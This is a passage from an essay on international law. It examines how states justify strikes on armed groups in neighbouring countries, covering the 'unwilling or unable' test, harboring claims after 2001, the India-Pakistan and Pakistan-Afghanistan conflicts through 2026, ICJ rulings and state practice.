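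The evidence that India's government borrowed from Washington in 2019 is weak. The New Republic's *India Adopts Bush's "Hot Pursuit" Principle* calls the strike "a page from the American playbook" and reports that Indian television analysts defended it as established American practice. But the article wrongly places Osama bin Laden and the Taliban in Pakistan in September 2001, and Gokhale's published remarks cite imminent danger, not hot pursuit.

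In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India responded in May with Operation Sindoor, a series of strikes on targets including Bahawalpur and Muridke, towns in Pakistan's heartland associated with the armed groups Jaish-e-Mohammad and Lashkar-e-Taiba. According to South Asian Voices, Indian officials complained that Pakistan had taken "no demonstrable step" against terrorist infrastructure. Both countries then used cruise missiles, drones and, for the first time in their conflict, short-range ballistic missiles.

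After the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India would no longer distinguish between terrorists and a government that sponsors them. This closely resembles Bush's "no distinction" formula of September 2001, though it is narrower in one way, because sponsoring a group involves more than sheltering it. Modi still went further than Indian officials had in 2016 and 2019, when they were careful to say that they were striking only militants. He was warning that after the next attack India might hold Pakistan's government to account as well.

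### Pakistan as the accused state

Pakistan had long rejected such arguments. *Switched Sides*, a student post from the Fordham International Law Journal, recounts that Pakistan's foreign ministry called American drone strikes in the country counterproductive, illegal and a violation of its sovereignty, and that its parliament also condemned them.

In February 2021 Munir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, restated the position at an informal meeting of Security Council members. He argued that the UN Charter does not allow force to prevent "future" or "anticipatory" attacks, according to Dawn's *UN Charter outlaws use of force, Pakistan reminds UNSC* (2021). India had justified the Balakot strike as preventing such an attack. In 2003 Akram had also made the fullest legal case against Israel's strike on Syria.

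He left room for an exception, though. He said Pakistan was facing attacks by groups based in a neighboring state and supported by a third state, meaning Afghanistan and India. Pakistan had respected its neighbors' territory, he said, but it had a right of self-defense "against the state which is sponsoring these terrorist attacks". He was reserving a right to use force against the sponsor and did not mention a right to bomb the host, but Pakistan bombed Afghanistan fourteen months later.

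### Iran and Pakistan trade strikes in January 2024

On 16 January 2024 Iran attacked what it said were Jaish al-Adl bases in Pakistan. The Sunni militant group had killed 11 Iranian security personnel in the town of Rask a month earlier. Pakistan called the strikes "completely unacceptable" and illegal, and argued that countries should coordinate against terrorism rather than act alone.

Two days later, Pakistan did the same to Iran, striking Baloch separatists whom it accused of using "ungoverned spaces inside Iran". Its foreign ministry said it had credible intelligence of an impending attack. Each government said that it respected the other's territorial integrity, and each was attacking militants who came from its own country. Iran condemned the Pakistani strike as an attack on "non-Iranian villagers", then reminded Pakistan of its duty to keep armed groups from setting up bases on Pakistani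 soil.

RSIL, a Pakistani research society for international law, found that neither Pakistan nor Iran had reported its strikes to the Security Council, although Article 51 requires this. Pakistan claimed a right under the UN Charter, while Iran claimed no legal right. RSIL also argues that neither government had shown that it suffered an armed attack by the group it bombed. That seems too strict in Iran's case, given the deaths at Rask, unless an attack of that size is too small to count as an armed attack.

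The society also defends Pakistan by arguing that Iran's strikes were an armed attack and Pakistan was responding to them. But Pakistan did not hit anything Iran had used. Bombing Baloch separatists could prevent another Iranian strike only by sending a message to Tehran, and Israel's raid on Ain es Saheb had the same weakness. The society concedes that Pakistan's complaint against Iran lost credibility once Pakistan had acted on similar grounds.

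The exchange ended there. Iran's foreign ministry appealed to "good neighborliness and brotherhood" and turned to the war in Gaza. The symmetry probably helped, since each government could tell its public that it had punished terrorists, and neither could easily demand an apology.

### Pakistan turns the claim on Afghanistan

Pakistan's conflict with Afghanistan has been much bloodier. The Tehrik-e-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), or Pakistani Taliban, fights Pakistan's government. It is separate from the Afghan Taliban but allied with them, and its leaders have pledged allegiance to the Afghan Taliban's leaders. Attacks in Pakistan rose sharply after the Afghan Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. South Asian Voices counted more than 1,200 people killed in such attacks in 2025.

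Pakistan first bombed Afghanistan in April 2022, in the border provinces of Khost and Kunar, and again in March and December 2024. It argued that the Afghan authorities were unwilling or unable to deal with the threat, according to Fair Observer. In October 2025 it extended its strikes to Kabul and Kandahar. The foreign ministry would not comment on them until Afghan forces retaliated, when it said that Pakistan had been defending itself against both the TTP and the Afghan government. Like Colombia in 2008, Pakistan gave its legal reasons only after attacking. Qatar and Turkey brokered a ceasefire in October, but Pakistan resumed bombing in November.

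The accusation that Afghanistan shelters the TTP has solid support. UN monitors have reported that the group operates from Afghan territory with relative impunity. Naseer Ahmad Faiq, who holds Afghanistan's seat at the UN but was appointed by the government the Taliban overthrew, partly agrees. He told the Security Council in June 2026 that the Taliban's "continued links with the terrorist groups" threatened the region, though he also condemned Pakistan's strikes (transcript in United Nations, *The situation in Afghanistan*).

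The Taliban deny giving the TTP a safe haven and describe the group as a homegrown Pakistani problem that predates their return to power. They have in turn accused Pakistan of sheltering fighters from Islamic State, which attacks the Taliban.

### The war that began in February 2026

In February 2026 a bomber killed 32 people at a mosque in Islamabad, and militants killed 11 security personnel in Bajaur district. On the night of 21 February, hours after another attack killed two soldiers, Pakistan bombed seven sites it described as camps and hideouts. It claimed to have "conclusive evidence" that leaders in Afghanistan had directed the attacks. UNAMA (2026), the UN mission in Afghanistan, received credible reports that the strikes had killed at least 13 civilians in one province. Afghanistan's mission to the UN, led by Faiq, complained to the Security Council about the strikes, according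 to KabulNow's *Afghanistan's UN mission files complaint at Security Council over Pakistani airstrikes* (2026).

The Taliban promised a response, and on 26 February their forces fired on Pakistani border posts. Pakistan then began a much larger operation, Ghazb-e-Lil-Haq. The Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan's actions in self-defence against terrorist attacks and military provocations from Afghanistan* (2026) cites self-defense and the UN Charter, and accuses both the Taliban and India of "active support and backing" for the militants. Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, told the Security Council on 9 March that elements of the Taliban had chosen "complicity", according to The News' *Terrorism from Afghan soil 'grave threat' to region, Pakistan tells UNSC* (2026).

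By mid-March Pakistan claimed to have hit 73 locations from the air. Its targets now included the Taliban's own forces. *Sovereignty or Sanctuary?*, a South Asia Times opinion article that supports the strikes, lists an ammunition depot at an army corps headquarters in Kabul among the targets. Striking the Taliban's forces was closer to what the United States did in 2001, but the Taliban had just attacked Pakistan's army, which is enough to explain the strikes even if Pakistan was not following the American example.

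The border attack also gave Pakistan a more conventional legal ground, because one state's armed forces had fired on another's. The strength of that ground depends on whether the strikes of 21 February were lawful self-defense. If they were, the Taliban had no right to retaliate; otherwise, the Taliban could claim self-defense.

The deadliest strike hit the Omid drug rehabilitation center in Kabul on the evening of 16 March, as many patients were breaking their Ramadan fast. Early counts found at least 143 dead, and Faiq later told the Council that the UN had verified at least 269 deaths. Ahmad maintained that Pakistan had hit drone stores and ammunition depots, not a medical facility, according to Aaj News' *Pakistan tells UN* (2026). The center stands on an old NATO base, which might explain a mistake, but satellite images showed no weapons or military vehicles there, according to Fordham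 International Law Journal. The UN mission counted 372 Afghan civilians killed in the first three months of the year, so this strike seems to account for more than seventy percent of them.

### From the April ceasefire to December

A ceasefire in April reduced the violence for about two months. On 8 June Ahmad warned the Council that time for the Taliban to act was "rapidly running out" (Dure Akram, *Taliban must act against TTP, BLA or face self-defence action*, 2026). Pakistan bombed three Afghan provinces the following night. It claimed to have killed 26 militants, while Kabul said that 13 civilians had died, 11 of them children (The Pioneer, *Pakistan confirms Air Strikes on alleged TTP hideouts in Afghanistan*, 2026). One day's warning gave the Taliban little chance to comply, though Pakistan had been making the same demand for years.

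The two sides' accounts of later strikes differed just as widely. After more strikes in late June, the Taliban said that 36 civilians had died. In September, Pakistan said it had killed 28 militants, while Taliban officials reported three dead civilians, according to Hindustan Times' *India strongly condemns Pakistani airstrikes on Afghanistan* (2026). China tried to mediate, and in November Pakistan also welcomed an American offer to do so but insisted that the Taliban first commit to concrete action against the militants, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan welcomes US mediation, urges Afghan Taliban to address security concerns* (2026).

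In early December, militants attacked the Reko Diq copper and gold project in Balochistan, southwestern Pakistan, and killed at least eight people, including two South Africans and an Australian. The Balochistan Liberation Front, a separatist group unconnected to the TTP's religious cause, claimed responsibility, according to 杨's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *巴基斯坦称空袭阿富汗 打死30余名恐怖分子*. Pakistan said the attackers had planned the attack in Afghanistan on behalf of Indian intelligence. Afghanistan and India both denied this.

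On the night of 7 December, Pakistan bombed a compound in Nimroz province and claimed to have killed more than three dozen militants. An Afghan police spokesman said the strike had hit a security post and killed three officers, according to ABC News' *Pakistan airstrike on Afghanistan security post kills 3 and wounds 4* (2026). On 9 December, Afghanistan's defense ministry said its forces had retaliated with air strikes in Balochistan that killed or wounded 24 Pakistani soldiers and intelligence officers. Reuters could not confirm this, according to Al-Monitor's *Afghanistan says it struck targets in Pakistan's Balochistan in retaliation for airstrikes* (2026).

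### Pakistan's legal case

In *A case for self-defence*, published in The News, a Pakistani Supreme Court advocate defends the strikes by citing Article 51, Resolution 1373, and the 2020 Doha Agreement. Resolution 1373 does show that Afghanistan has a duty not to harbor terrorists. The Doha Agreement is less useful because the Taliban made it with the United States, and promised to stop groups from using Afghan soil to threaten the security of "the United States and its allies".

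The article in South Asia Times adds that the Taliban have a weaker claim to sovereign protection because they are only a de facto authority. But sovereignty over territory belongs to the state rather than the government, so Afghanistan would keep it even if nobody recognized the Taliban.

Dawn's *Kabul* (2026), by a former caretaker law minister, makes the most careful argument. It defends the difficult position that Pakistan could lawfully bomb Afghanistan but India could not lawfully bomb Pakistan, arguing that the "unwilling or unable" test gives different results in the two cases.

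Pakistan suffered 80 attacks in February 2026, 146 in March and 85 in April, or more than three a day, so the former law minister considers another attack always imminent. Kabul says it has not authorized the attacks but has completely failed to prevent them, which makes it unable to stop them. Pakistan's defense minister believes Kabul is only pretending to be unable and has a secret deal with India, which would make it unwilling. The former law minister concludes that Kabul is both unable and unwilling.

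He argues that Pakistan is neither. It has better police, courts and intelligence than Afghanistan and much firmer control of its territory. He points to favorable reviews by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses how countries combat terrorist financing. He writes that the men India was trying to kill at Bahawalpur and Muridke were already facing legal action in Pakistan, and that India has not proved that Pakistan was behind the Pahalgam attack. He argues that India should have asked for a criminal investigation.

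### Whether the distinction holds

This argument is partly persuasive, because a state that suffers attacks every day has a better claim to be responding to a continuing attack than one that strikes two weeks after a single massacre. Marko Milanovic defended Colombia's raid on similar grounds. But the former minister counts every attack in Pakistan without showing how many came from Afghanistan. The Nimroz strike also looks much more like India's strikes than he allows, because Pakistan launched it within days of one attack and said the planners were at the site and preparing another.

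His standard of proof is harder to defend. He faults India for not proving that Pakistan was responsible for the Pahalgam attack, but he asks only whether Kabul prevented attacks on Pakistan, and accepts that it may not have authorized any. Under the "unwilling or unable" test, a claimant does not have to prove that the host state was behind the attack. If India must prove this, so must Pakistan, and its legal case for bombing Afghanistan becomes much weaker. If failure to stop a group is enough, India only needs to show that Jaish-e-Mohammad and Lashkar-e-Taiba still operate from Pakistan.

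Pakistan's strength also counts against it, because a capable state cannot plead inability. If armed groups do operate from its territory, the natural inference is that it tolerates them. The former minister answers that for 18 years no international forum has identified Pakistani support for terrorism "inside mainland India". "Mainland" excludes Kashmir, where the attacks at Uri in 2016, on the police in 2019 and at Pahalgam in 2025 took place. He also mentions Pakistan's long-standing policy that Kashmiris have a right to outside support, and Akram told Council members in 2021 that this right extends to armed struggle. These positions make it hard to call Pakistan plainly willing to stop attacks in Kashmir, though they do not prove that it helped with any of them.

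Afghanistan's failure is also less clear-cut than he suggests. *Pakistan Welcomes China's Mediation but Says More Action Needed* (Rahmati, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Pakistan said Taliban measures against the TTP had had limited impact, thereby acknowledging that the Taliban had taken some. India could likewise say that Pakistan's court cases against militants have had limited impact.

The argument therefore works better against particular Indian strikes than as a general defense of Pakistan. Pakistan can fairly ask what imminent attack India was preventing when it struck Bahawalpur. But Pakistan can't be the only judge of whether it passes the test, because it insists on deciding for itself whether Afghanistan does.

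### India condemns what it had done

On 9 March 2026 India's ambassador called Pakistan's strikes on Afghanistan "flagrant violations of international law", of the UN Charter and of state sovereignty (Parvathaneni, *UNSC Meeting on the Situation in Afghanistan*, 2026). In June India's foreign ministry called another round of strikes a "blatant act of aggression" and an assault on Afghanistan's sovereignty, according to *India strongly condemns Pakistan air strikes on Afghan territory* (IANS, 2026).

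He also accused Pakistan of hypocrisy for praising international law while bombing civilians during Ramadan. He had a strong point about the civilians, but one of his figures looks wrong. He cited the UN mission as saying the strikes had killed 185 civilians by 6 March. If 269 people died at the rehabilitation center ten days later, only about a hundred of the 372 deaths the mission counted for the whole quarter happened elsewhere. He may have included the injured.

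More seriously, Parvathaneni's objection based on sovereignty would also condemn Balakot and Operation Sindoor, and he did not explain how they differed. In the same speech he called for international action against Jaish-e-Mohammad and Lashkar-e-Taiba, the groups India had bombed in Pakistan. India could have argued that its strikes were smaller and more accurate, or that Pakistan's evidence was worse. But these arguments are about how and when to use force on another state's territory, so by making them India would have conceded that such force is sometimes lawful.

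Dawn's *Pakistan, India trade barbs at UN Security Council over Afghanistan* (2026) reported that Ahmad replied that India was itself sponsoring the TTP from Afghanistan. In June he called India's appeal to international law "laughable" and described India as a serial violator of it.

### How each use weakens the next objection

An accused state can object to a strike in principle, arguing that nobody may attack a group on another state's soil without that state's consent. It can also object on the facts, arguing that there was no camp, that it was already acting against the group, or that the strike killed civilians. Once a state has made a harboring claim of its own, its objection in principle is much less convincing, and it has to rely on its factual objections.

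Pakistan's arguments have moved from the law toward the facts. In 2021 Akram was still defending a general rule against anticipatory force. By 2026 the former law minister was arguing that Pakistan passes the "unwilling or unable" test, which answers India only if the test matters. This shift makes disputes harder to resolve, because outsiders can see that a plane crossed a border but usually cannot check the intelligence about who was in a compound.

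South Asian Voices points out that Pakistan has more to lose than India does from the use of the harboring argument. Pakistan has weaker conventional forces, so it depends more on other governments to condemn Indian attacks, and those governments can now cite Pakistan's own actions in Afghanistan as a reason not to. The analysis also finds that Pakistan's justification in February 2026 was almost identical to India's, including the complaint that the host had taken no substantive action. Such phrases are too common to prove copying, but Pakistan's officials had heard India's version for a decade and could have learned it from India rather than the United States.

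Losing credibility evidently does not stop governments from objecting to strikes by others. Pakistan had already bombed Afghanistan when it condemned Iran in 2024, and India had struck Pakistan three times when it condemned Pakistan in 2026. The lost credibility may do them little harm unless other states care about consistency. India's example also did not simply cause Pakistan's strikes, because Pakistan faced several attacks a day and had its own reasons to bomb the TTP.

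A claim against one state could also become a claim against another. After the Nimroz strike, Pakistan's information minister said that the dead included the main liaison between Indian intelligence and the Afghan Taliban. If Pakistan's leaders believe this, Akram's 2021 position would let them claim self-defense against India as the sponsor. Chatham House's *Afghanistan and Pakistan are facing 'open war'. De-escalation is needed* (2026) warned in March that Pakistani suspicions of Indian involvement in Kabul could fuel hostilities between the two countries. Modi has already said that India will treat governments that sponsor terrorists the same way it treats the terrorists, so India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, now each have a stated reason to hold the other's government responsible for the next attack.

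## Whether repeated claims changed the law on self-defense

The law on self-defense has changed only partly to accommodate the harboring claims that governments have made repeatedly since 2001. Many more governments now accept that a private group can commit an armed attack. But the "unwilling or unable" test has not become a rule for all states, because few have endorsed it and some openly reject it.

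### How a claim becomes law

A rule of customary international law forms when a large and varied group of states consistently behaves in a certain way and accepts that the law requires or allows that behavior. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*. Governments everywhere roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, for example, but no rule requires them to, because they don't see it as a legal matter.

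New customary law often begins when a state breaks an existing rule and claims a right to do so. If enough other states make or accept the same claim, the right becomes law for everyone. The state's justification matters as much as its act. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, reasoned that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by citing an exception confirms the rule. Russia, Israel and Pakistan all cited self-defense, and none argued that states are free to attack each other. The ban on force has therefore survived their claims, and the dispute is about how wide the exception has become.

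Article 51 is also part of a treaty, which makes it harder to change. Mexico, a persistent critic of the test, accepts that states can change the article's meaning through the way they apply it, but only if their practice reflects agreement among the Charter's parties (Permanent Mission of Mexico to the United Nations, *Mexico's position paper on the interpretation and application of Article 51*, 2025). Those parties include almost every state.

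It is hard to prove that states accept a supposed rule as law when the rule only permits something. In the Opinio Juris post *Eric Posner Rejects the "Unwilling or Unable" Test!*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller points to a footnote in which Deeks admits that she found no states clearly claiming to follow the test out of legal obligation. She had found none rejecting it either. John Dehn, another lawyer, replied in the comments that a state that uses force openly must believe it has the right to do so. Heller answered that governments sometimes break the law knowingly, and that a strike alone does not reveal which legal theory the attacker had in mind. Heller has the better argument. Iran, for example, bombed Pakistan in 2024 without claiming any legal right, so it is hard to say what rule its strike supports.

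### What the International Court of Justice decided

Nicaragua had sued the United States for backing rebels against its government and mining its harbors. The United States argued that it was helping to defend El Salvador, where Nicaragua had allegedly armed rebels. The ICJ rejected this defense. It held that a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands across a border to use force on the scale of an attack by regular troops. It also held that giving rebels weapons or logistical support may be illegal but is not an armed attack.

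This is a serious obstacle to the harboring doctrine, because sheltering a group usually helps it less than arming it does. If supplying weapons does not expose a government to force in self-defense, letting fighters camp on its territory should not either.

In 2005 the ICJ ruled on Congo's case against Uganda, which had sent troops deep into Congo. Uganda argued that it was defending itself against rebels based there. The judges found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved in the rebels' attacks, and rejected the argument. They declined to decide whether the law allows self-defense against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces" when no state is behind them. Two judges, Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma, wrote separately that it does.

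In a counterclaim, Uganda complained that successive Congolese governments had supported or tolerated the rebels. For the years when Congo was called Zaire, the ICJ ruled that a government's failure to act against rebels in a remote border region did not amount to tolerating them. That ruling helps host states that are too weak to act, such as Georgia in 2002, although Georgia was also partly unwilling.

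Mexico cites the Congo case as confirming that a state may not use force against a private group abroad without the host's consent or the Security Council's authorization. The judgment does not confirm this, because the judges left open whether a state may act in self-defense against large-scale attacks by such groups. The ICJ's 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's barrier in the West Bank supports Mexico better, because it describes Article 51 as covering an armed attack by one state against another.

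### The letters about Islamic State

Islamic State, a jihadist group, seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. Iraq asked the United States for help and consented to strikes on its territory. The United States and its partners also bombed the group in Syria without asking the Syrian government. Because Article 51 requires states to report self-defense to the Security Council, many of them had to put their legal reasoning in writing.

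In its letter of 23 September 2014, the United States relied on the "unwilling or unable" test and argued that Syria "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself". This differed from Bush's accusation that the Taliban harbored terrorists, since Syria's army was fighting Islamic State. *The 'Unwilling or Unable' Test* (Corten 2016) points out that the United States also ignored Deeks's first condition, to seek the host state's consent or cooperation.

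Canada and Australia adopted the American position late. In October 2014 Canada's foreign minister told parliament that there was no legal basis for striking in Syria, but the following March Canada endorsed the test in a letter to the Council. Australia's prime minister, Tony Abbott, said in September 2014 that the legalities in Syria were "quite different" from those in Iraq, and Australia endorsed the test a year later. Corten concludes that both governments acted for political reasons rather than from legal conviction. He may be right about their motives, but governments often change their legal views when their interests change, and both governments put their new view on record.

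Other members of the coalition avoided the phrase. Britain sent three letters in 2014 and 2015 without using it, though Prime Minister David Cameron used it in statements to Parliament. France cited Article 51 in September 2015 and gave almost no reasoning. Bahrain, Jordan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates took part in the campaign in Syria but, according to Corten, sent the Council no report.

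Germany and Belgium made a narrower claim. In December 2015 Germany argued that states could act in self-defense because Islamic State had occupied part of Syria and the government no longer had effective control there. Belgium made a similar argument in June 2016. Both cited Resolution 2249, which the Security Council had adopted after the group's attacks in Paris in November 2015. The Council had called on states to take "all necessary measures, in compliance with international law" in the territory the group held, but it did not authorize force or mention self-defense. A rule that applied only where a group had taken territory from the government's control would cover very few groups. It would not cover the FARC in Ecuador or Hamas's delegation in Qatar, because neither held territory there.

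### Turkey in Iraq and Syria

Turkey has used the test for longer than most states. It has fought the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) for decades, partly by attacking the group's bases in northern Iraq. Deeks records that in July 1996 Turkey's foreign minister told the Council that force becomes inevitable if a neighbor is "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory" by attackers. The American letter of 2014 contains exactly the same phrase, so if either government borrowed it from the other, the United States borrowed it from Turkey.

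In July 2015 Turkey invoked the test again, this time in Syria. That December it told the Council that Islamic State and the PKK both threatened it from areas "beyond the reach of the Iraqi Government", and claimed a right of self-defense. Within days the League of Arab States condemned a Turkish incursion into Iraq as a violation of sovereignty and demanded that Turkey withdraw immediately.

Corten treats this as evidence that Arab states reject the test, though he admits their legal reasons are hard to determine. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because several of the League's members were bombing Syria without its consent at the time. They may have been defending Iraq, a fellow member, rather than a principle. Turkey's record is unusually consistent, but one state's practice can't create a rule for other states.

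### Counting the states

Several lawyers have tried to count supporters and opponents. In 2016 Deeks and Elena Chachko, in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, wrote that a growing number of states believed such force could be lawful. Brunnée and Toope (2018), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, reviewed that survey and concluded that it overstated support. In the most recent of these counts, Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021), the legal scholar Adil Haque sorted the positions that states took at an informal meeting of Security Council members that February.

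| Count | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corten, to January 2016 | Legal arguments made at the UN by the 15 states bombing Syria in the US-led coalition | 4 explicit, 1 implicit, 10 that did not invoke the test |
| Deeks and Chachko, October 2016 | States' attitudes to the test, including statements made outside the UN | 10 explicit, 3 implicit, 9 ambiguous, 4 opposed |
| Brunnée and Toope, May 2017 | Clear support for the test itself, with most weight on letters to the Council | 4 unequivocal, 1 ambiguous |
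| Just Security, February 2021 | Views on force against private groups without the host's consent | 9 expansive, 1 intermediate, 4 restrictive, 7 ambiguous, 13 unclear or silent |

The totals differ mainly because the papers used different rules for counting states. Deeks and Chachko counted Britain as a supporter because of Cameron's statements, while Brunnée and Toope called its support ambiguous because its letters never mention the test. Deeks and Chachko also counted Germany, which Brunnée and Toope excluded because its argument was narrower. Haque asked a broader question, whether states accept self-defense against private groups on another state's territory. His nine "expansive" states do, but not all of them endorsed the test, and only some, including Australia and the Netherlands, used its wording.

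The number of claims has continued to grow. In a January 2025 paper, Mexico counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021, and at least 13 states that since 2014 have reported military action beyond what it thinks the article allows. Neither figure measures support for the test, since one state can send many letters and the 78 invocations include every kind of self-defense claim. Since then, Israel has struck Doha and Pakistan has greatly expanded its bombing of Afghanistan.

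A generous tally from these sources gives 17 supporters among the UN's 193 members: the 13 explicit and implicit supporters of 2016, plus Azerbaijan, Denmark, Estonia and Pakistan. Eight states have been counted as opponents: Cuba, Ecuador, Syria and Venezuela in 2016, and Brazil, China, Mexico and Sri Lanka in 2021. Some of the 17 have since qualified their support, including Russia, which argued in 2021 that a state must ask for a host's consent if the host is doing all it can against the terrorists. The other 168 states have been ambiguous or have not taken an individual position.

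### Does silence count as agreement?

With so many states uncommitted, supporters of the test would have a much better case if silence counted as agreement. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a failure to react over time can be evidence of acceptance, but only if states were "in a position to react and the circumstances called for some reaction".

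Mexico argues that most states are not in that position. Letters under Article 51 are formally public, but the UN does not circulate them to all members, and they are hard to find without the document number. Small delegations lack the staff to search for them. By Mexico's count, the Security Council also left ten letters undiscussed in 2020, seven in 2021, one in 2022 and four in 2023.

Mexico has tried to arrange a debate open to all UN members. In 2018 the 33 states of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States expressed concern about the rising number of these letters, many of which arrived after states had used force, and called for an open discussion. Since 2022 Mexico has repeatedly asked a UN committee on the Charter to put the subject on its agenda. The committee works by consensus, and Mexico says that a few states, all of which have invoked the test, have blocked the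 request. If so, those states would be in a weak position to argue that other states' silence shows agreement.

Mexico's explanation works well for obscure letters but less well for the campaign in Syria, which was widely reported. Corten has a better explanation for the silence there. Syria did not formally protest against the American-led strikes until September 2015, a year after they began, and the intervening states did not argue self-defense in the Council's debates during that year. Other governments therefore had no legal argument to answer. Many probably also wanted Islamic State defeated and saw no reason to object to those fighting it. That would make their silence evidence that they tolerated this campaign, but not that they accepted a general rule.

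### The case for the test

Deeks mainly argues that the test limits force. Without it, a state under attack might claim the right to strike its attackers wherever they were, even if the host state was about to arrest them.

She also argues that the test has a long history. Under the older law of neutrality, a state at war could act against enemy forces on neutral territory if the neutral state would not or could not stop them from using it. Heller objects that this law applied only to wars between states and to rebels recognized as belligerents. The legal scholar Marty Lederman, commenting on Heller's post, pointed to the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into New York to destroy a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. He said Britain and the United States agreed on the principle and disagreed only on whether the Americans had been unwilling or unable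 to act. The *Caroline* is a precedent, but an agreement between two nineteenth-century governments does not establish what UN members accept today.

The most persuasive argument for the "unwilling or unable" test is that a victim state may otherwise have no remedy. If a state may respond only when a government is behind the attack, a capable independent group can keep attacking from a country whose government cannot stop it. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, argues that Article 51 covers any armed attack, whoever commits it. He thinks a state defending itself against such an attack is excused from responsibility for incidentally violating the host's sovereignty. He criticizes both the "unwilling or unable" test and the older rules.

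The test can also lead to conclusions that a claimant would dislike. Shah (2020), in *The 'Unable' and 'Unwilling' Test in International Law*, proposes six criteria, including a reasonable time for the host to act. He concludes that American strikes in Pakistan without its consent would be unlawful because Pakistan is willing and able to act, but that Pakistani strikes in Afghanistan's uncontrolled border areas are lawful. He wrote before the Taliban retook Kabul, so his conclusion about Afghanistan may no longer hold.

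### The case against it

Corten's central objection is that the test requires states to succeed against armed groups, not just to try. States have a duty not to support or tolerate armed groups that attack other countries, and a government that makes a reasonable effort has met that duty. Under the American version of the test, however, Syria lost its protection from foreign force because it had failed to defeat Islamic State, even though it had fought the group.

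Another objection is that the attacker decides for itself whether the host has failed. Brunnée and Toope accept that the test has some merit as a way to think about whether force is necessary, but object that it gives others no objective standard for reviewing the decision. Pakistan, for example, insists on judging Afghanistan but disputes India's judgment of Pakistan.

The test also leaves the host state's own rights unclear. In another Just Security article, Haque asks what happens to the host's rights not to be attacked and to defend itself against the intervening state. If the host keeps both rights, it could lawfully shoot down the intervening state's planes, but if it loses them, a government that has attacked nobody has less protection than the Charter provides.

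The broadest opposition comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states that mostly stayed outside the Cold War blocs. In September 2016 it declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". Brunnée and Toope give this statement considerable weight because of the number of states behind it. The statement deserves some weight, but it does not mention the test, and the movement's members include India, Pakistan, Iran and Colombia, which have all attacked groups on a neighbor's territory.

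### Does the test expose some regions more than others?

Brunnée and Toope report that critics have found the test applied only to states in the Global South, and they add that mainly powerful Western states promote it. Mexico similarly warns that states can invoke it arbitrarily against postcolonial countries. A government that is willing to act but too weak to do so has a particularly bad choice between consenting to foreign strikes and suffering them without consent.

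The charge is largely right about the targets. This is partly because armed groups tend to settle where governments are weak, but strong states also have less to fear from the test because they can retaliate. No claimant has bombed a Western capital for sheltering a dissident group, even when the government there did little about the group.

The charge is less accurate about the states claiming self-defense, since Turkey, India, Pakistan and Iran are not Western powers and each has struck a neighbor. The test now exposes weaker states to strikes by their neighbors as well as by the United States.

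### What is settled and what is not

No one seriously disputes the Charter's ban on force, its exceptions for self-defense and Security Council authorization, or the duty to deny terrorists a safe haven. The rule that a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands to carry out a large attack is equally settled.

Governments' views have changed most on whether a private group can commit an armed attack. Brunnée and Toope find that states now accept much more widely than before 2001 that it can. But Mexico still holds that a state must be responsible for the attack, and Haque agrees. In *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, Marxsen and Peters summarize a debate among three scholars who each reached a different answer.

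It is still contested whether a state attacked by a group may strike that group in another state that neither consented to the strike nor took part in the attack. In 2014 Deeks wrote that the "unwilling or unable" test was "starting to seem less controversial" (quoted in Opinio Juris, *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the "Unwilling or Unable" Test*, 2014). That was optimistic, because in 2021 China told Security Council members that such force requires the host state's consent, and Brazil, Mexico and Sri Lanka took the same view.

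Supporters also disagree about when the right begins and ends. Australia, Britain, Estonia and the Netherlands limit it to an actual or imminent attack. The United States argues that it need not show that another attack is imminent before each new strike on a group that has already attacked. On 25 February 2021, the day after the informal meeting, American aircraft hit Iraqi militias' facilities in Syria. In its report to the Council, the United States complained that the militias were using Syrian territory, but it did not allege that they had launched any attack from there.

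The harboring doctrine has gained less legal support than the test. In their letters about Islamic State, governments claimed a right to strike the group, not the Syrian government. Brunnée and Toope read even the American and British letters of October 2001 narrowly, as relying on the Taliban's active support for al-Qaeda. A state that wants to attack a host government's own forces still has to show that the government took part in the original attack, not just that it sheltered the attackers.

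## Whether the American example caused the later claims

The American example gave governments that made later claims useful language and made it harder for Washington to object, but it probably caused few of their threats and strikes. Most of these governments had been fighting the same groups for years, and Israel was making harboring claims as early as 1968. When a government started hitting new kinds of targets, it was usually long after 2001.

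Other states may still have copied the American example, because they have copied American claims before. In 1945 the United States claimed the resources of the continental shelf off its coasts, and other coastal states soon made similar claims, some of them much larger. A new right that adds to a government's power appeals to any government. But a right to use force is riskier to exercise than a right to seabed oil, so governments may copy the claim without acting on it.

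### The warnings of September 2002

Predictions of copying began as soon as the White House published its National Security Strategy on 20 September 2002. Critics cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Plan Likely to Further Isolate U.S* thought Russia, India and Pakistan could claim the same right against their neighbors. Graham Allison, a Harvard government professor, told the newspaper that attacks could increase significantly if something between preemption and prevention "came to be the general international understanding". CBS News reported that three days after the strategy appeared, former vice president Al Gore warned that "the reign of fear" would replace the rule of law if other nations asserted the same right. The Nation's *Bush Jumps the Gun With Preemptive Strikes* argued that the American posture would encourage aggression by states such as India.

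A senior administration official told the Los Angeles Times that Russia and India could not credibly invoke the doctrine over Chechnya or Kashmir. The official thought the world would easily recognize when a state was using it as cover for "naked aggression", for example when there was an underlying political dispute that could be resolved. This was too optimistic, because nearly every later claimant had such a dispute, including Israel. Yet a year later Bush defended Israel's strike on Syria.

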